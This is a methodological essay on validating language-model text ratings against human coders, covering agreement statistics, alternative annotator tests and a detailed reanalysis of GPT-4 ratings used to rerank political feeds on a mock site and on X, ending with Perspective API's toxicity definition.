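Kappa is exactly 0, and so is F1 for the "present" category. The 99 percent agreement is correct too, but a program that labeled all 200 texts "absent" would also reach it. F1 can also mislead, because some papers average it over all categories. Here the plain average over "present" and "absent" is about .50, while weighting each category by how common it is gives .985.

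Alpha has a different weakness with so few cases, which shows up when the model's answers change slightly:

| The model marks | Agreement | Nominal alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of the 2 posts | 99% | −0.003 |
| One of the 2, and one other post | 99% | 0.50 |
| One of the 2 | 99.5% | 0.67 |
| Both | 100% | 1 |

If the model finds one of the two positive posts instead of neither, alpha rises from about zero to .67. A model that finds neither could still be one that would find most such posts in a larger sample, since the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall runs from 0 to about 84 percent. The near-zero alpha therefore gives no evidence for the model, but it doesn't show that the model is bad. Jia and colleagues' test set had about two positive posts for each of two of their eight variables.

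The only real solution is to include more positive cases. If 1 percent of posts are positive, a random sample would need about 5,000 posts to include 50 positive ones, so an enriched sample is usually the only practical option.

It also helps to separate whether something occurs from how strong it is. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had models and people rate chatbot replies to distressed Reddit users on nine behaviours. Raters first recorded whether a behaviour was present, then rated its severity from 1 to 4. The researchers chose this design partly because weighted kappa is unstable when a behaviour is rare. Separate ratings also show whether a rater overlooked the behaviour or thought it milder than others did.

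### How well people agree with each other

An alpha of .50 between a model and human coders may be poor or about as good as anyone could expect, depending on how well the coders agree with each other. That agreement is the human benchmark, and papers should always report it next to the model's result. But the comparison is easy to get wrong, because an average of several ratings is better than a single rating.

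Suppose each person's score is the post's true level plus some independent error, and any two people's scores correlate at .40. In an average of five people's scores, many of the errors cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters whose scores correlate at r:

> reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If individual raters correlate .40 with each other, the average of five raters has a reliability of 5 × .40 / (1 + 4 × .40), or .77. A model that makes as much error as one rater has an expected correlation with that average of √(.40 × .77), or .55. A paper could therefore truthfully report that the model agrees with the human average (.55) better than the raters agree with each other (.40), even though the model is no better than any of them. A fair comparison also correlates one rater with the average of the other four, which gives an expected correlation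 of .54, almost the same as the model's.

The same arithmetic limits how closely any model's ratings can match human ratings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) had 151 people rate replies from 25 language models on five traits, such as how guarded or how deferential a reply was. The reliability of the models' average human scores ranged from .31 to .62, depending on the trait, so even perfect ratings would be expected to correlate with those averages at only .55 to .78.

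Repeated runs give a model a similar advantage. Smolinski and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three experts on technology acceptance. Each expert read the 15 iPhone reviews once, using the same instructions as the model, while GPT-4's score for each review was its most frequent answer over 50 runs. The experts agreed with GPT-4 more than with each other on three of the four variables, and almost equally on the fourth. Smolinski and colleagues concluded that the model can be as useful as a human expert.

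Their statistic makes that conclusion doubtful. They rejected kappa and the intraclass correlation because the 0 code for missing information is not part of the ordered scale, and because some raters hardly varied their answers. Instead they used a weighted percentage agreement, which penalizes each mismatch by up to 16 points. The penalty between a 3 and any other answer is at most 4, so a rater who gave every review a 3 without reading it would agree with every expert at .75 or better. GPT-4's average agreement with the experts was .87 for performance expectancy (roughly, whether the product does its job), but .73, .67 and .60 for the other three variables, all below that .75 minimum. The result for performance expectancy is encouraging, but the other three give little reason for confidence in either the model or the experts.

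A benchmark also depends on who the human raters are. Chi and colleagues measured, among other behaviours, endorsement, where a reply agrees with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame. Two language models agreed substantially with clinically trained raters. Lay raters did worse. Their majority vote found only 60 percent of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified, and correctly cleared 86 percent of the replies without endorsement (the specificity). A team that had used only lay raters would have counted many of the models' correct ratings as errors.

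### The alternative annotator test

None of these figures tells a team whether the agreement is good enough to use the model in place of people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes or a no. It compares the model with each coder in turn:

1. At least three people label the same set of posts.
2. The team sets one coder aside. For each post, it measures how well that coder matches the remaining coders, and how well the model matches them.
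3. It works out the share of posts on which the model does at least as well as the coder, and the share on which the coder does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
4. It tests whether the model's share is larger than the coder's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. It repeats this for every coder and corrects for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders.

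"Matching" means the proportion of the other coders who chose the same category label or, for numerical scores, a small root mean squared error.

The test includes an allowance, ε, because human labels are expensive and a model may be worth using even if it is slightly worse than a person. Calderon and colleagues set ε to .1 when the coders are crowdworkers, .15 for skilled annotators and .2 for experts. The choice can decide the outcome. Suppose the model matches the other coders better than one coder does on 16 of 100 posts, the coder does better on 20, and they tie on 64. Counting ties for both, the shares are .80 for the model and .84 for the coder. The model wins clearly with an allowance of .2 (p is about .005) but not with .1 (p is about .16). Because a "win" can mean that the model is a little worse than the person, within a margin the team chose, the report should state that margin.

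Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best answer on their test is the coders' majority vote for categories and their mean for numerical scores. A model that always gave that answer would do at least as well as every individual coder on every post. This is the advantage of averaging again, and it makes the answer a sensible target when the team wants one score per post, but a poor one when the disagreement itself is of interest. If a panel's seven Republicans put a joke about the president in one category and its three Democrats put it in another, the ideal model under this test gives the Republicans' answer.

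The basic test works poorly for rare attitudes. If three coders all mark the same 2 of the 200 posts and the model marks none, the model ties with each coder on 198 posts and loses on 2. The difference between the shares is .01, well within any of the allowances, so the model beats all three coders even though it missed both marked posts. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which teams studying rare attitudes should use.

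*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compares alphas instead of shares. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the posts, with three human labels for each, and computes alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and computes alpha again. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of the samples, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the human alpha). If the human alpha is .70, for example, the drop must be less than .03.

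The model that marks nothing fails this version, because replacing one of three unanimous coders with it cuts alpha from 1 to about .50, and unanimous coders leave no margin for a drop. The newer test also works when different people have labelled different posts, as often happens with crowdworkers. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues tried, 11 did not meet the requirements of the older tests.

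But when the coders barely agree, the margin becomes wide and passing means little. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above .1, but began to pass below that. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least .2. Neither test can detect errors that the model and the coders share. For example, if the codebook leaves out polite calls to ignore an election, and the coders and the model all miss them as a result, the model can still pass.

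A model can also pass with the whole panel of annotators but fail with a group within it. Omar and colleagues ran their test on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, whose annotators fell into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with all the annotators together, but only Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model, passed within every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed in the group of Latinx annotators.

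### How many human labels a check needs

Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 texts. With the stricter allowance of .1, the models that passed generally needed 100 to 150 texts. Omar and colleagues found similar results. In their basic simulation, a model more accurate than the humans passed 88 percent of the time with 100 texts and 98 percent with 200, while a less accurate model passed less than 5 percent of the time. Samples should be larger when the labels are yes-or-no or when few annotators rate each text.

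A basic check of one variable requires about 300 human judgements, three for each of 100 posts. Checking all eight AAPA variables would require 2,400. Most projects can manage that, but the check only assesses the model's overall performance on fairly common categories. An attitude that occurs in 1 percent of posts will appear, on average, once in a random sample of 100. The sample also won't reliably show whether the model is harsher on one party's posts than on the other's, because it would include only about 50 posts from each.

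Smolinski and colleagues used only 15 reviews, far below these numbers, to spare the experts' time. With so few, one changed answer can shift the agreement between two raters by almost .07.

### A validation workflow

A study from the London School of Economics shows how the check fits into a whole project. Bunt, Goddard and colleagues, in *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*, used GPT-4o on three tasks that need some interpretation: finding reported speech in online diaries, finding places in Reddit conversations where one person prompts another to clear up a misunderstanding, and classifying the harm that patients reported in complaints to NHS hospitals. They had 1,500 hand-coded texts for each task. Their procedure, with the human benchmark added, looks like this:

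1. People code the sample, and the team records how well they agree.
2. The team puts two thirds of the texts aside.
3. It develops the prompt on the remaining third, checking semantic, content and predictive validity as it goes.
4. It freezes the prompt.
5. It runs the frozen prompt on the two thirds and reports the result.

Semantic validity concerns whether the model's interpretation of the terms in the prompt matches the researchers'. In the complaints task, a team could ask the model to define "harm" and check whether the definition includes a patient's distress as well as injury. A prompt with only physical examples of harm would fall short on content validity, since the model might leave out a complaint about months of anxiety. Predictive validity here means how well the model's labels predict the human ones. (Wallach and colleagues use the same term for predicting something outside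 the text.) Bunt and colleagues tested predictive validity twice, in an exploratory check during development and a confirmatory test on the held-out texts.

Keeping two thirds of the texts for confirmation leaves 1,000 for the test. A category that occurs in 5 percent of them would appear about 50 times, which is enough for a rough estimate of recall.

Bunt and colleagues also see the development stage as a chance to improve the concept itself. A model's explanation for a label may reveal that the researchers' definition was vague or that a human coder made a mistake. But if the researchers change the human codes after reading these explanations, agreement will rise partly because the codes have moved towards the model's labels, which makes the development figures hard to interpret. The codes for the held-out texts therefore need to come from people who have not seen any model output.

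Simons and colleagues, who treat model ratings as a form of psychological measurement, first check whether the model answers several versions of the same question consistently, which requires no human labels. If it doesn't, there is little point in collecting human scores, because an unreliable measure will correlate poorly with everything, including good measures of the same construct.

Simons and colleagues split their tweets into three roughly equal parts. They used one part to find out which items belonged together, another to measure internal consistency, and the last to compare the scores with outside evidence. This let them check each decision on data they hadn't used to make it. For outside evidence, they suggest using data that platforms already record, such as the forum a post appeared in or the reactions it received, so a team doesn't always have to pay for new labels.

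They tested whether the extra items helped by comparing them with a single plain prompt that asked whether the tweet's author felt strongly about the issue. The scores based on several items were much better at distinguishing supportive tweets from tweets with no stance. On tweets against a cause, however, the single prompt's scores went weakly in the expected direction, while the longer scales' scores went in the wrong direction. A simple baseline like this is worth including in any check because it can show where a more elaborate instrument has gone wrong.

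### Results for other constructs

Researchers have checked model ratings for a wide range of psychological and social constructs. The most demanding of these checks is *Can an Algorithm Tell How Spiritual You Are?* (2025), which compared GPT models' scores for texts with trained assistants' scores and with other measures of the writers. In one study, students wrote about their goals and filled in questionnaires on spirituality, religiousness and mental health. In another, adults wrote short essays, kept diaries for five weeks and completed behavioural measures of spirituality. The models' scores were very similar to the assistants' scores, and both had equivalent associations with the other measures.

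| Construct | Texts | Model | Human benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirituality (*Can an Algorithm Tell How Spiritual You Are?*) | 6,597 texts by 2,199 students; 714 by 357 adults | GPT models | Trained assistants; the writers' own reports, diaries and behaviour | On a par with the trained assistants |
| Technology acceptance (Smolinski and colleagues) | 15 product reviews | GPT-4, most frequent answer of 50 runs | Three experts, mutual agreement .77, .72, .51 and .54 | Agreement with the experts .87, .73, .67 and .60 |
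| Emotional support (Chi and colleagues) | 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6 | Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 | Clinically trained raters | Substantial agreement |
| Traits shown in model outputs (Contreras) | 2,500 replies by 25 models, 300 of them also rated by people | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 151 people, ICC for single replies .18 to .43 | Correlation across the 25 models from .25 (deference) to .63 (guardedness), mean .51 |
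| Loneliness (Omar and colleagues) | Up to 300 texts | 11 models | Alpha .90 | Alpha .18 to .61 with a model in place of one human; none passed |
| Persuasion (Omar and colleagues) | Up to 300 texts | 11 models | Alpha .31 | Alpha .01 to .18 with a model in place of one human; none passed |

The four agreement figures for technology acceptance refer, in order, to performance expectancy, effort expectancy (ease of use), social influence and facilitating conditions (the support available to users).

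The rows are not directly comparable. Contreras's correlations are between averages for whole models, which even out much of the error in individual ratings. They show that the judges and the people broadly agree on which models are more guarded, but are weaker evidence of agreement on a particular reply. The alphas from Omar and colleagues are for panels of two people and one model, so they partly reflect how well the two people agree with each other. For loneliness, the best panel's alpha of .61 implies an agreement of only about .47 between the model and a person.

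Newer models still often fail such tests. Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, among them Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35 percent of the 201 pairings of model and dataset when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47 percent when each model used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. The two studies used different datasets and tests, so their results don't show that models have become worse.

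The choice of prompt made less difference than the choice of dataset. The pass rate was 37 percent with a plain instruction, 35 percent with a prompt that included worked examples, and 41 percent with a majority vote over several prompts. Examples had helped more in the earlier study, where four of them brought two models over the threshold on a dataset of rated summaries. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the examples showed the models how people spread their scores over the scale.

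### Why models rate some constructs better than others

How much people agree with each other does not reliably predict how well models will do. On loneliness, human alpha was .90, yet every model failed. In a dataset of moral judgements about everyday anecdotes, people agreed only modestly (alpha .38), but swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to .45.

How directly a text's wording reveals the construct may be a better predictor of whether a model passes. Every text model passed on a dataset of sentiment in restaurant reviews, where diners tend to say what they thought of the food. When Calderon and colleagues split a dataset on emotional support for queer teenagers into ten aspects, all six models passed on sensitivity and none passed on four others. The aspects the models struggled with often required more emotional intelligence or knowledge of context. Results were similarly split on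 the paper's skin-lesion dataset, which was tested only on models that could process images. Those models could judge colours but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders.

Contreras's two extremes are consistent with this. A guarded reply usually contains a refusal or a warning that a rater can point to. A deferential one stays within the scope of the request and withholds judgement, so raters have to notice what the reply leaves out. People also rated deference less reliably, with a reliability of .31 for their average ratings, compared with .62 for guardedness. But noise in the human ratings can't be the whole explanation, because reliability was also .31 for verbosity, where the judges' correlation with people was .53. With only 25 models, all of these correlations are imprecise, and the confidence interval for the deference correlation runs from −.21 to .59.

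The verbosity ratings also show that a model can agree with people while relying on a different cue. Raters judged a statement about unrequested extras, such as disclaimers and offers of further help. The model judges' scores correlated at .87 with the number of words in a reply, compared with .44 for the human scores. The judges would probably score a reply as too verbose even when the question needed a long answer. Testing them on long replies without padding would reveal this problem, which an overall correlation with human ratings can't.

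Specific definitions probably help as well, though no study here tested this directly. Chi and colleagues asked their judges about nine narrow behaviours rather than whether a reply was supportive. Each behaviour had a definition and required a yes-or-no decision before any score. In a factor analysis of the ratings, endorsement was almost unrelated to soothing (a correlation of .04). This difference largely disappeared when they asked people for general impressions. The chatbot endorsed users' views more often when told to act as a close friend than as a therapist, yet lay raters found the two versions about equally helpful.

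## Results for partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes

In 2023, Jia and colleagues tested their eight-variable codebook for antidemocratic attitudes by comparing GPT-4's ratings with those of two human coders. They also used both sets of ratings to rearrange political feeds, then measured how readers felt about the other party. A year later, Piccardi and colleagues applied the same variables to people's own feeds on X.

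### GPT-4 and the two coders

On the 200 posts not used to develop the prompts, GPT-4's totals correlated with the coders' totals at .75 (Spearman), and alpha was .78. The average gap was 1.2 points on a scale from 8 to 24. The two coders belonged to the research team and had written the codebook.

| Variable | Alpha between the coders | Alpha between GPT-4 and the coders | Posts with the same score |
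|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | .889 | .806 | 90.5% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | .798 | about −.09 | 72.5% |
| Support for partisan violence | .697 | .730 | 90.0% |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | .798 | .321 | 97.5% |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | .810 | .689 | 89.0% |
| Social distrust | .775 | .608 | 79.0% |
| Social distance | .807 | .685 | 77.5% |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | .756 | .507 | 56.0% |
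| Total | .895 | .778 | |

Averaged over the eight variables, GPT-4 gave the same score as the coders 81.5 percent of the time, barely more than the 79.2 percent a program would have reached by always answering 1. The alphas varied widely across the variables. GPT-4's agreement with the coders was close to the coders' agreement with one another on partisan animosity and slightly higher on partisan violence. On biased evaluation of facts, GPT-4 gave a different score from the coders on 88 of the 200 posts.

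The two lowest alphas are for support for undemocratic practices and support for undemocratic candidates. Jia and colleagues attribute both to the rarity of such support, since the coders gave 99 percent of the posts a 1 on each scale. That explanation fits undemocratic candidates, where GPT-4 and the coders differed on only five posts. When almost every post is rated 1, five disagreements are enough to lower alpha to .32.

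GPT-4 and the coders differed on 55 posts when rating support for undemocratic practices. The coders scored only about two posts above 1, so GPT-4 gave the higher score in nearly all of those 55 cases. The rarity of this attitude alone would not lead a model to detect it in more than a quarter of the posts. The printed scoring rule might explain the higher scores, because it gives a 2 to any post with name-calling or emotion, even if the post supports nothing undemocratic.

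The rule for partisan violence has the same form, and the published figures for it are precise enough to calculate the counts from them. If neither GPT-4 nor the coders gave any post a 3, only one split of the 200 posts produces 90 percent agreement, an average F1 of .865 and an alpha of .730. In that split, they agreed on a 1 for 141 posts and a 2 for 39, and disagreed on the other 20.

On these counts, the coders gave at least 39 posts a 2 for partisan violence. Under the rule, a 2 means that a post has name-calling or emotion but does not support violence. Those 39 posts should also have received a 2 for undemocratic practices, yet the coders scored only about two posts that high. They seem to have followed the printed rule for violence and a stricter one for undemocratic practices, perhaps the one printed for undemocratic candidates, which requires support before a post can get a 2. GPT-4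 seems to have followed the printed rule both times. This would explain why two variables with identical rules have such different alphas, but only the individual ratings could confirm it.

If so, both alphas would mostly reflect how the raters treated insults and strong feeling. The alpha of −.09 is then poor evidence that GPT-4 can't recognise support for undemocratic practices, and the alpha of .73 is equally poor evidence that it can recognise support for violence.

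### What the total conceals

The total's alpha of .778 is higher than GPT-4's alpha on seven of the eight variables. A sum often has a higher alpha than most of its parts, because separate errors partly cancel while whatever the variables share adds up. These eight variables share mainly emotion and name-calling, so two raters who agreed on little else would still agree fairly well on the total.

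The published results suggest that some of GPT-4's errors cancelled out. Across the 200 posts, it gave at least 50 more points than the coders did for undemocratic practices alone, yet its totals tended to be slightly lower than theirs. It must have scored some other variables lower than the coders did. Errors that cancel don't affect a feed sorted by total score, but a researcher studying one of the eight attitudes would have to account for them.

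The average gap of 1.2 points is also larger than it sounds for a scale with a 16-point range, because most posts were near the bottom of the scale. The coders scored an average post above 1 on only about 1.7 of the eight variables, so a program that gave every post the minimum total of 8 would have been off by between 1.7 and 3.3 points on average, which is more than GPT-4 was.

Jia and colleagues point out that the errors on the two rare variables hardly affected the overall ranking, because those variables hardly varied in the coders' ratings either. This is also a limitation of the total. Undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates added almost nothing to the coders' totals, and partisan violence added what looks like another count of insults and emotion. A platform that used the total to demote support for stolen elections or political violence would be ranking posts almost entirely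 by other things.

### Two experiments with a mock feed

For the first experiment, in March 2023, the researchers built PolitiFeed, a website that resembled a social media feed and used the 405 Facebook posts that the coders had rated. They randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to seven groups. Six groups each read 60 posts, taking about seven minutes on average, and the seventh saw no feed. Everyone then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, which the researchers reversed so that a higher number meant more animosity.

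The main comparison was with an engagement feed, which put the posts with the most likes, comments and shares at the top. The downranking feed put posts with high antidemocratic totals at the bottom. Two other feeds kept the engagement order, but one replaced the high-scoring posts and the other blurred them behind a warning. The remaining two feeds didn't use the coders' ratings. One balanced liberal and conservative posts, and the other showed posts in reverse chronological order.

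| Condition | Difference in animosity from the engagement feed, in degrees | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideologically balanced feed | −0.95 | −.06 | .65 |
| Content warnings | −3.21 | −.18 | .10 |
| Removal and replacement | −4.48 | −.20 | .04 |
| Chronological feed | −4.82 | −.23 | .02 |
| Downranking | −4.97 | −.25 | .02 |
| No feed | −8.07 | −.40 | <.001 |

Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention .2 is small. Downranking and the chronological feed each reduced animosity by about five degrees compared with the engagement feed, and differed from each other by 0.17 degrees. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this similarity, and suggest that engagement ranking may be the greatest risk and that a platform could consider plain chronological order. The result makes it harder to use the experiment as evidence for the ratings, because a feed that didn't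 use them worked just as well. Participants who read nothing had the lowest animosity, although the three-degree difference from downranking was not statistically significant.

The p-values also need some caution. Jia and colleagues planned to apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard for significance stricter when a study makes many comparisons, but the values in their table look uncorrected (a difference of 4.97 with a standard error of 2.11 gives .02 by the ordinary calculation). They compared every pair of the seven groups, which makes 21 comparisons. After correcting for all 21, the only differences still significant would be those involving the no-feed group. Downranking would miss the usual threshold even with a milder correction for just the six comparisons in their main hypothesis.

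Some results depended on people's party or how strongly partisan they were. Downranking and removal each differed significantly from the engagement feed among weak partisans but not among strong ones. Content warnings seemed to reduce animosity among Democrats but not Republicans, whose average animosity was slightly higher with warnings than with the engagement feed. Readers of the feed with warnings also felt a greater threat to freedom of speech than readers of any other feed (d from .57 to .77). Downranking and removal didn't raise this concern or lower satisfaction, and downranking didn't significantly change the time people spent reading.

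No feed changed readers' support for undemocratic practices. The researchers measured this support with four statements, including one that the reader's own party should not accept the results of elections it loses. Average agreement was only 15.6 out of 100, so it had limited room to fall. Jia and colleagues note that earlier work had also found this attitude harder to move than animosity. Another reason may be that few posts supported undemocratic practices. The coders' ratings of the test set imply that about 1 percent did, and if so, no rearrangement could have changed readers' exposure to such posts by much.

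The second experiment, in June 2023, is better evidence for the model because it compared GPT-4's ratings directly with the coders'. The 558 participants read an engagement feed, a feed that downranked posts using the coders' totals, or one that did so using GPT-4's. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the coders' ratings (d = −.27) and 69.3 with GPT-4's (d = −.25). Both reductions were significant, and these p-values do appear to include the correction. The researchers didn't measure support for undemocratic practices again. They also didn't include a chronological feed, so we don't know whether GPT-4's ratings would have done better than one.

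The near-identical averages for the coders' and GPT-4's feeds suggest that the model can replace the coders for this purpose, but the comparison is imprecise. With about 186 people per group, the data are compatible with a true difference as large as four or five degrees in either direction, which is nearly the size of the effect. Similar averages are also to be expected, because two feeds sorted by totals that correlate at .75 will put many of the same posts at the top.

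Large experiments during the 2020 US election found that giving people a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram did not measurably change how they felt about the other party. Jia and colleagues offer several explanations for why their mock feed did have an effect. Their participants read only political posts, which make up a few percent of an ordinary Facebook feed, and answered the thermometer question immediately afterwards. They were also all partisans recruited for the study. If these explanations are right, the experiment shows that changing an entirely political feed can have an immediate effect on partisans, but the effect of changing real feeds needs to be tested separately.

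### The field experiment on X

That test took place in the summer of 2024, without X's involvement. Piccardi and colleagues described it in a preprint that November, and *Science* published the revised article in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. They installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed, sent the posts to a server for scoring, and displayed them in a new order.

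For the first three of the ten days, every feed kept its original order as a baseline. With the threshold at four of the eight factors, about a third of the political posts counted as AAPA, or roughly one in ten of all the posts people saw. The 1,256 people who completed the study belonged to two parallel experiments, each with its own control group:

- In the reduced-exposure experiment (727 people), the extension moved AAPA posts far down the feed, and moved those with more factors further.
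- In the increased-exposure experiment (529 people), it inserted extra AAPA posts that X had recommended to other participants of the same party within the last 24 hours.

In an interview with Northeastern University, Jia stressed that the team had not removed any posts, because of concerns about censorship. A participant who scrolled far enough could still find the demoted posts.

The day after the experiment, participants with reduced exposure felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those with increased exposure felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results, at 3.24 degrees warmer and 2.56 degrees colder. The researchers compare the post-experiment changes to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. The experiment didn't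 follow participants beyond the day after it ended, so the effect may have faded within a week.

The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Most participants (74 percent) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so it is less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. How often people visited X, reposted or liked posts did not change significantly.

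Reduced exposure cut the number of AAPA posts people saw by 91 percent, whereas increased exposure raised it by 23 percent. For someone with an average feed, that is very roughly 15 fewer such posts a day against 4 more, but the two estimated effects were about the same size. Each inserted post may have had a stronger effect, since the system drew them from the 100 candidates with the highest scores. But the confidence intervals are so wide that one true effect could also be several times larger than the other.

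### Evidence for the labels on X

The preprint describes a classifier that labels posts "as accurately as trained annotators agree with each other", citing Jia and colleagues. But in their figures, the coders agreed with each other better than GPT-4 agreed with them on the total and on seven of the eight variables. The exception is partisan violence, where we can probably learn little about violence from a high alpha.

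The figures also come from the earlier instrument, not the one used on X. The change from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 may be the smaller problem, because Jia and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-3.5 and found comparable results. The change from a codebook to bare definitions is harder to judge. Given a definition that doesn't mention emotion or name-calling, the model may well identify support for undemocratic practices better than it did with the codebook, but it could be worse at recognising animosity, the codebook's strongest variable.

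Accuracy on the individual variables also matters more on X than it did on PolitiFeed, because of the four-factor threshold. Suppose a post expresses exactly four factors and the model recognises each one 90 percent of the time, independently. If it makes no false positives, it will find all four only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴), so it would miss about a third of such posts. False positives would also push some posts with fewer than four factors over the threshold. The model's mistakes are probably not independent, and it is less likely to miss posts with six or seven factors, but a good correlation between totals is only weak evidence that the model classifies posts near the threshold correctly.

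When a rating timed out, the system counted the factor as absent, so some AAPA posts must have stayed where they were. This error would tend to make the measured effect smaller.

Hand-coding a few hundred posts from the participants' feeds would answer most of these questions, including whether people would also classify a third of political posts on X as AAPA. Judging by their names, the data files released with *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* mainly cover surveys, exposure and engagement. Other researchers can use them to recheck how participants' feelings changed, but would need the posts to recheck the labels.

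### What the feed effects can show about the labels

The experiments give some evidence that the model's labels are right, but they don't fully validate them. People who saw fewer of the posts that the model labelled as likely to increase animosity felt less of it. Participants were assigned at random, so something about the posts that the system moved did affect their feelings towards the other party. If the model had picked posts with no bearing on those feelings, moving them should have had no effect.

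But the experiment doesn't identify what the posts had in common. A classifier that only marked angry or insulting political posts would overlap heavily with AAPA, because much political anger on X is aimed at the other party. Moving the posts it marked would probably also make people warmer or colder towards that party. The results that Piccardi and colleagues found are therefore consistent with either this crude classifier or a valid measure of antidemocratic attitudes.

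Several details fit the crude classifier at least as well. In the surveys inside the feed, reduced exposure lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, and increased exposure raised both by similar amounts. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased evaluation of facts predicted colder feelings at the end of the study, but they don't list support for violence, for undemocratic practices or for undemocratic candidates as predictors. This could mean that ordinary partisan hostility caused most of the effect, though participants' exposure to individual factors wasn't randomised, and an effect of a rarer factor would be harder to detect.

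An even simpler rival explanation for the reduced-exposure result is that participants saw less politics near the top of their feeds, because every post the system moved down was political. That alone might have made them feel a little warmer. PolitiFeed avoids this problem because all its posts were political, but its chronological feed did as well as downranking. The increased-exposure result has a similar problem, because the inserted posts also added politics to the feed.

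Distinguishing these explanations would take an experiment with more groups. It would remove AAPA posts from one group's feeds, the same number of equally angry or insulting political posts that are not AAPA from another's, and the same number of randomly chosen political posts from a third's. If the AAPA group became clearly warmer than the others, the label would be measuring something beyond anger and politics. This test would apply Campbell and Fiske's requirement of discriminant validity to effects on readers instead of correlations between scores.

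Even that design would test only the posts that the label covers, and the label leaves out most calm proposals to ignore an election. It also wouldn't test whether a higher score means more harm. Piccardi and colleagues moved many posts at once and measured the combined effect, which doesn't show that a post with seven factors does more harm than a post with four.

For a platform that only wants to reduce hostility between parties, the distinction between partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes may not matter much. If demoting these posts makes people feel warmer toward the other party, the platform can use the classifier even if its labels are wrong. The distinction does matter to a researcher who reports that a third of political posts on X express antidemocratic attitudes, and to a user whose angry but democratic complaint is demoted. Jia and colleagues raise the same concern,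 noting that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice and that protest is a critical part of political discourse.

### Rerunning the test with a newer model

All these agreement figures come from models that are several generations old. Repeating Jia and colleagues' test would be easy for anyone with the posts and the coders' ratings. It takes 1,600 prompts, eight for each of the 200 posts. These would cost about 30 dollars even at a hundred times the price per prompt that Simons and colleagues paid to rate tweets.

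A newer model might do better on variables that require some knowledge of context, such as biased evaluation of facts. On undemocratic practices, it could easily do as badly as GPT-4, or worse. If the coders used a stricter rule than the one in the prompt, a model that follows instructions more faithfully will give a 2 to every insulting or emotional post, and its alpha will stay near zero. Before rerunning the ratings with a newer model, someone would have to ask the two coders how they rated angry posts that supported nothing undemocratic, and add that rule to the prompt.

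## Results for toxicity and hate speech

Political scientists had a survey measure of partisan animosity before anyone used a model to rate posts for it, but toxicity has no such measure. Its usual definition comes from Perspective API, software that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score comments from 0 to 1. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make people leave a discussion.

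The service is free, and Jigsaw (2021) put its traffic at 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, counted 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. Many users will presumably prompt a language model instead, and will have to decide which definition to put in the prompt.

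### What the usual definition leaves open

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion. On a gardening forum, "Only an idiot prunes tomatoes in June" might be rude without driving anyone away, while a polite mention of a better forum might lead half the members to leave. Neither comment meets the full definition. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for Perspective's human raters required only one of the two conditions. A rater could therefore have labelled both comments toxic, so the software learned from labels that don't match the definition Jigsaw gave its users.

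It is also doubtful that toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds led people to spend less time there. Some readers leave when they see an insult and others stay to answer it, so a rater who sees only the comment has to guess which kind of reader will see it.

Perspective's scores also changed without notice, because Jigsaw retrained the software and kept no public record of versions. Researchers use RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings, to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. Rescoring the set with a later version of Perspective changed about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark.

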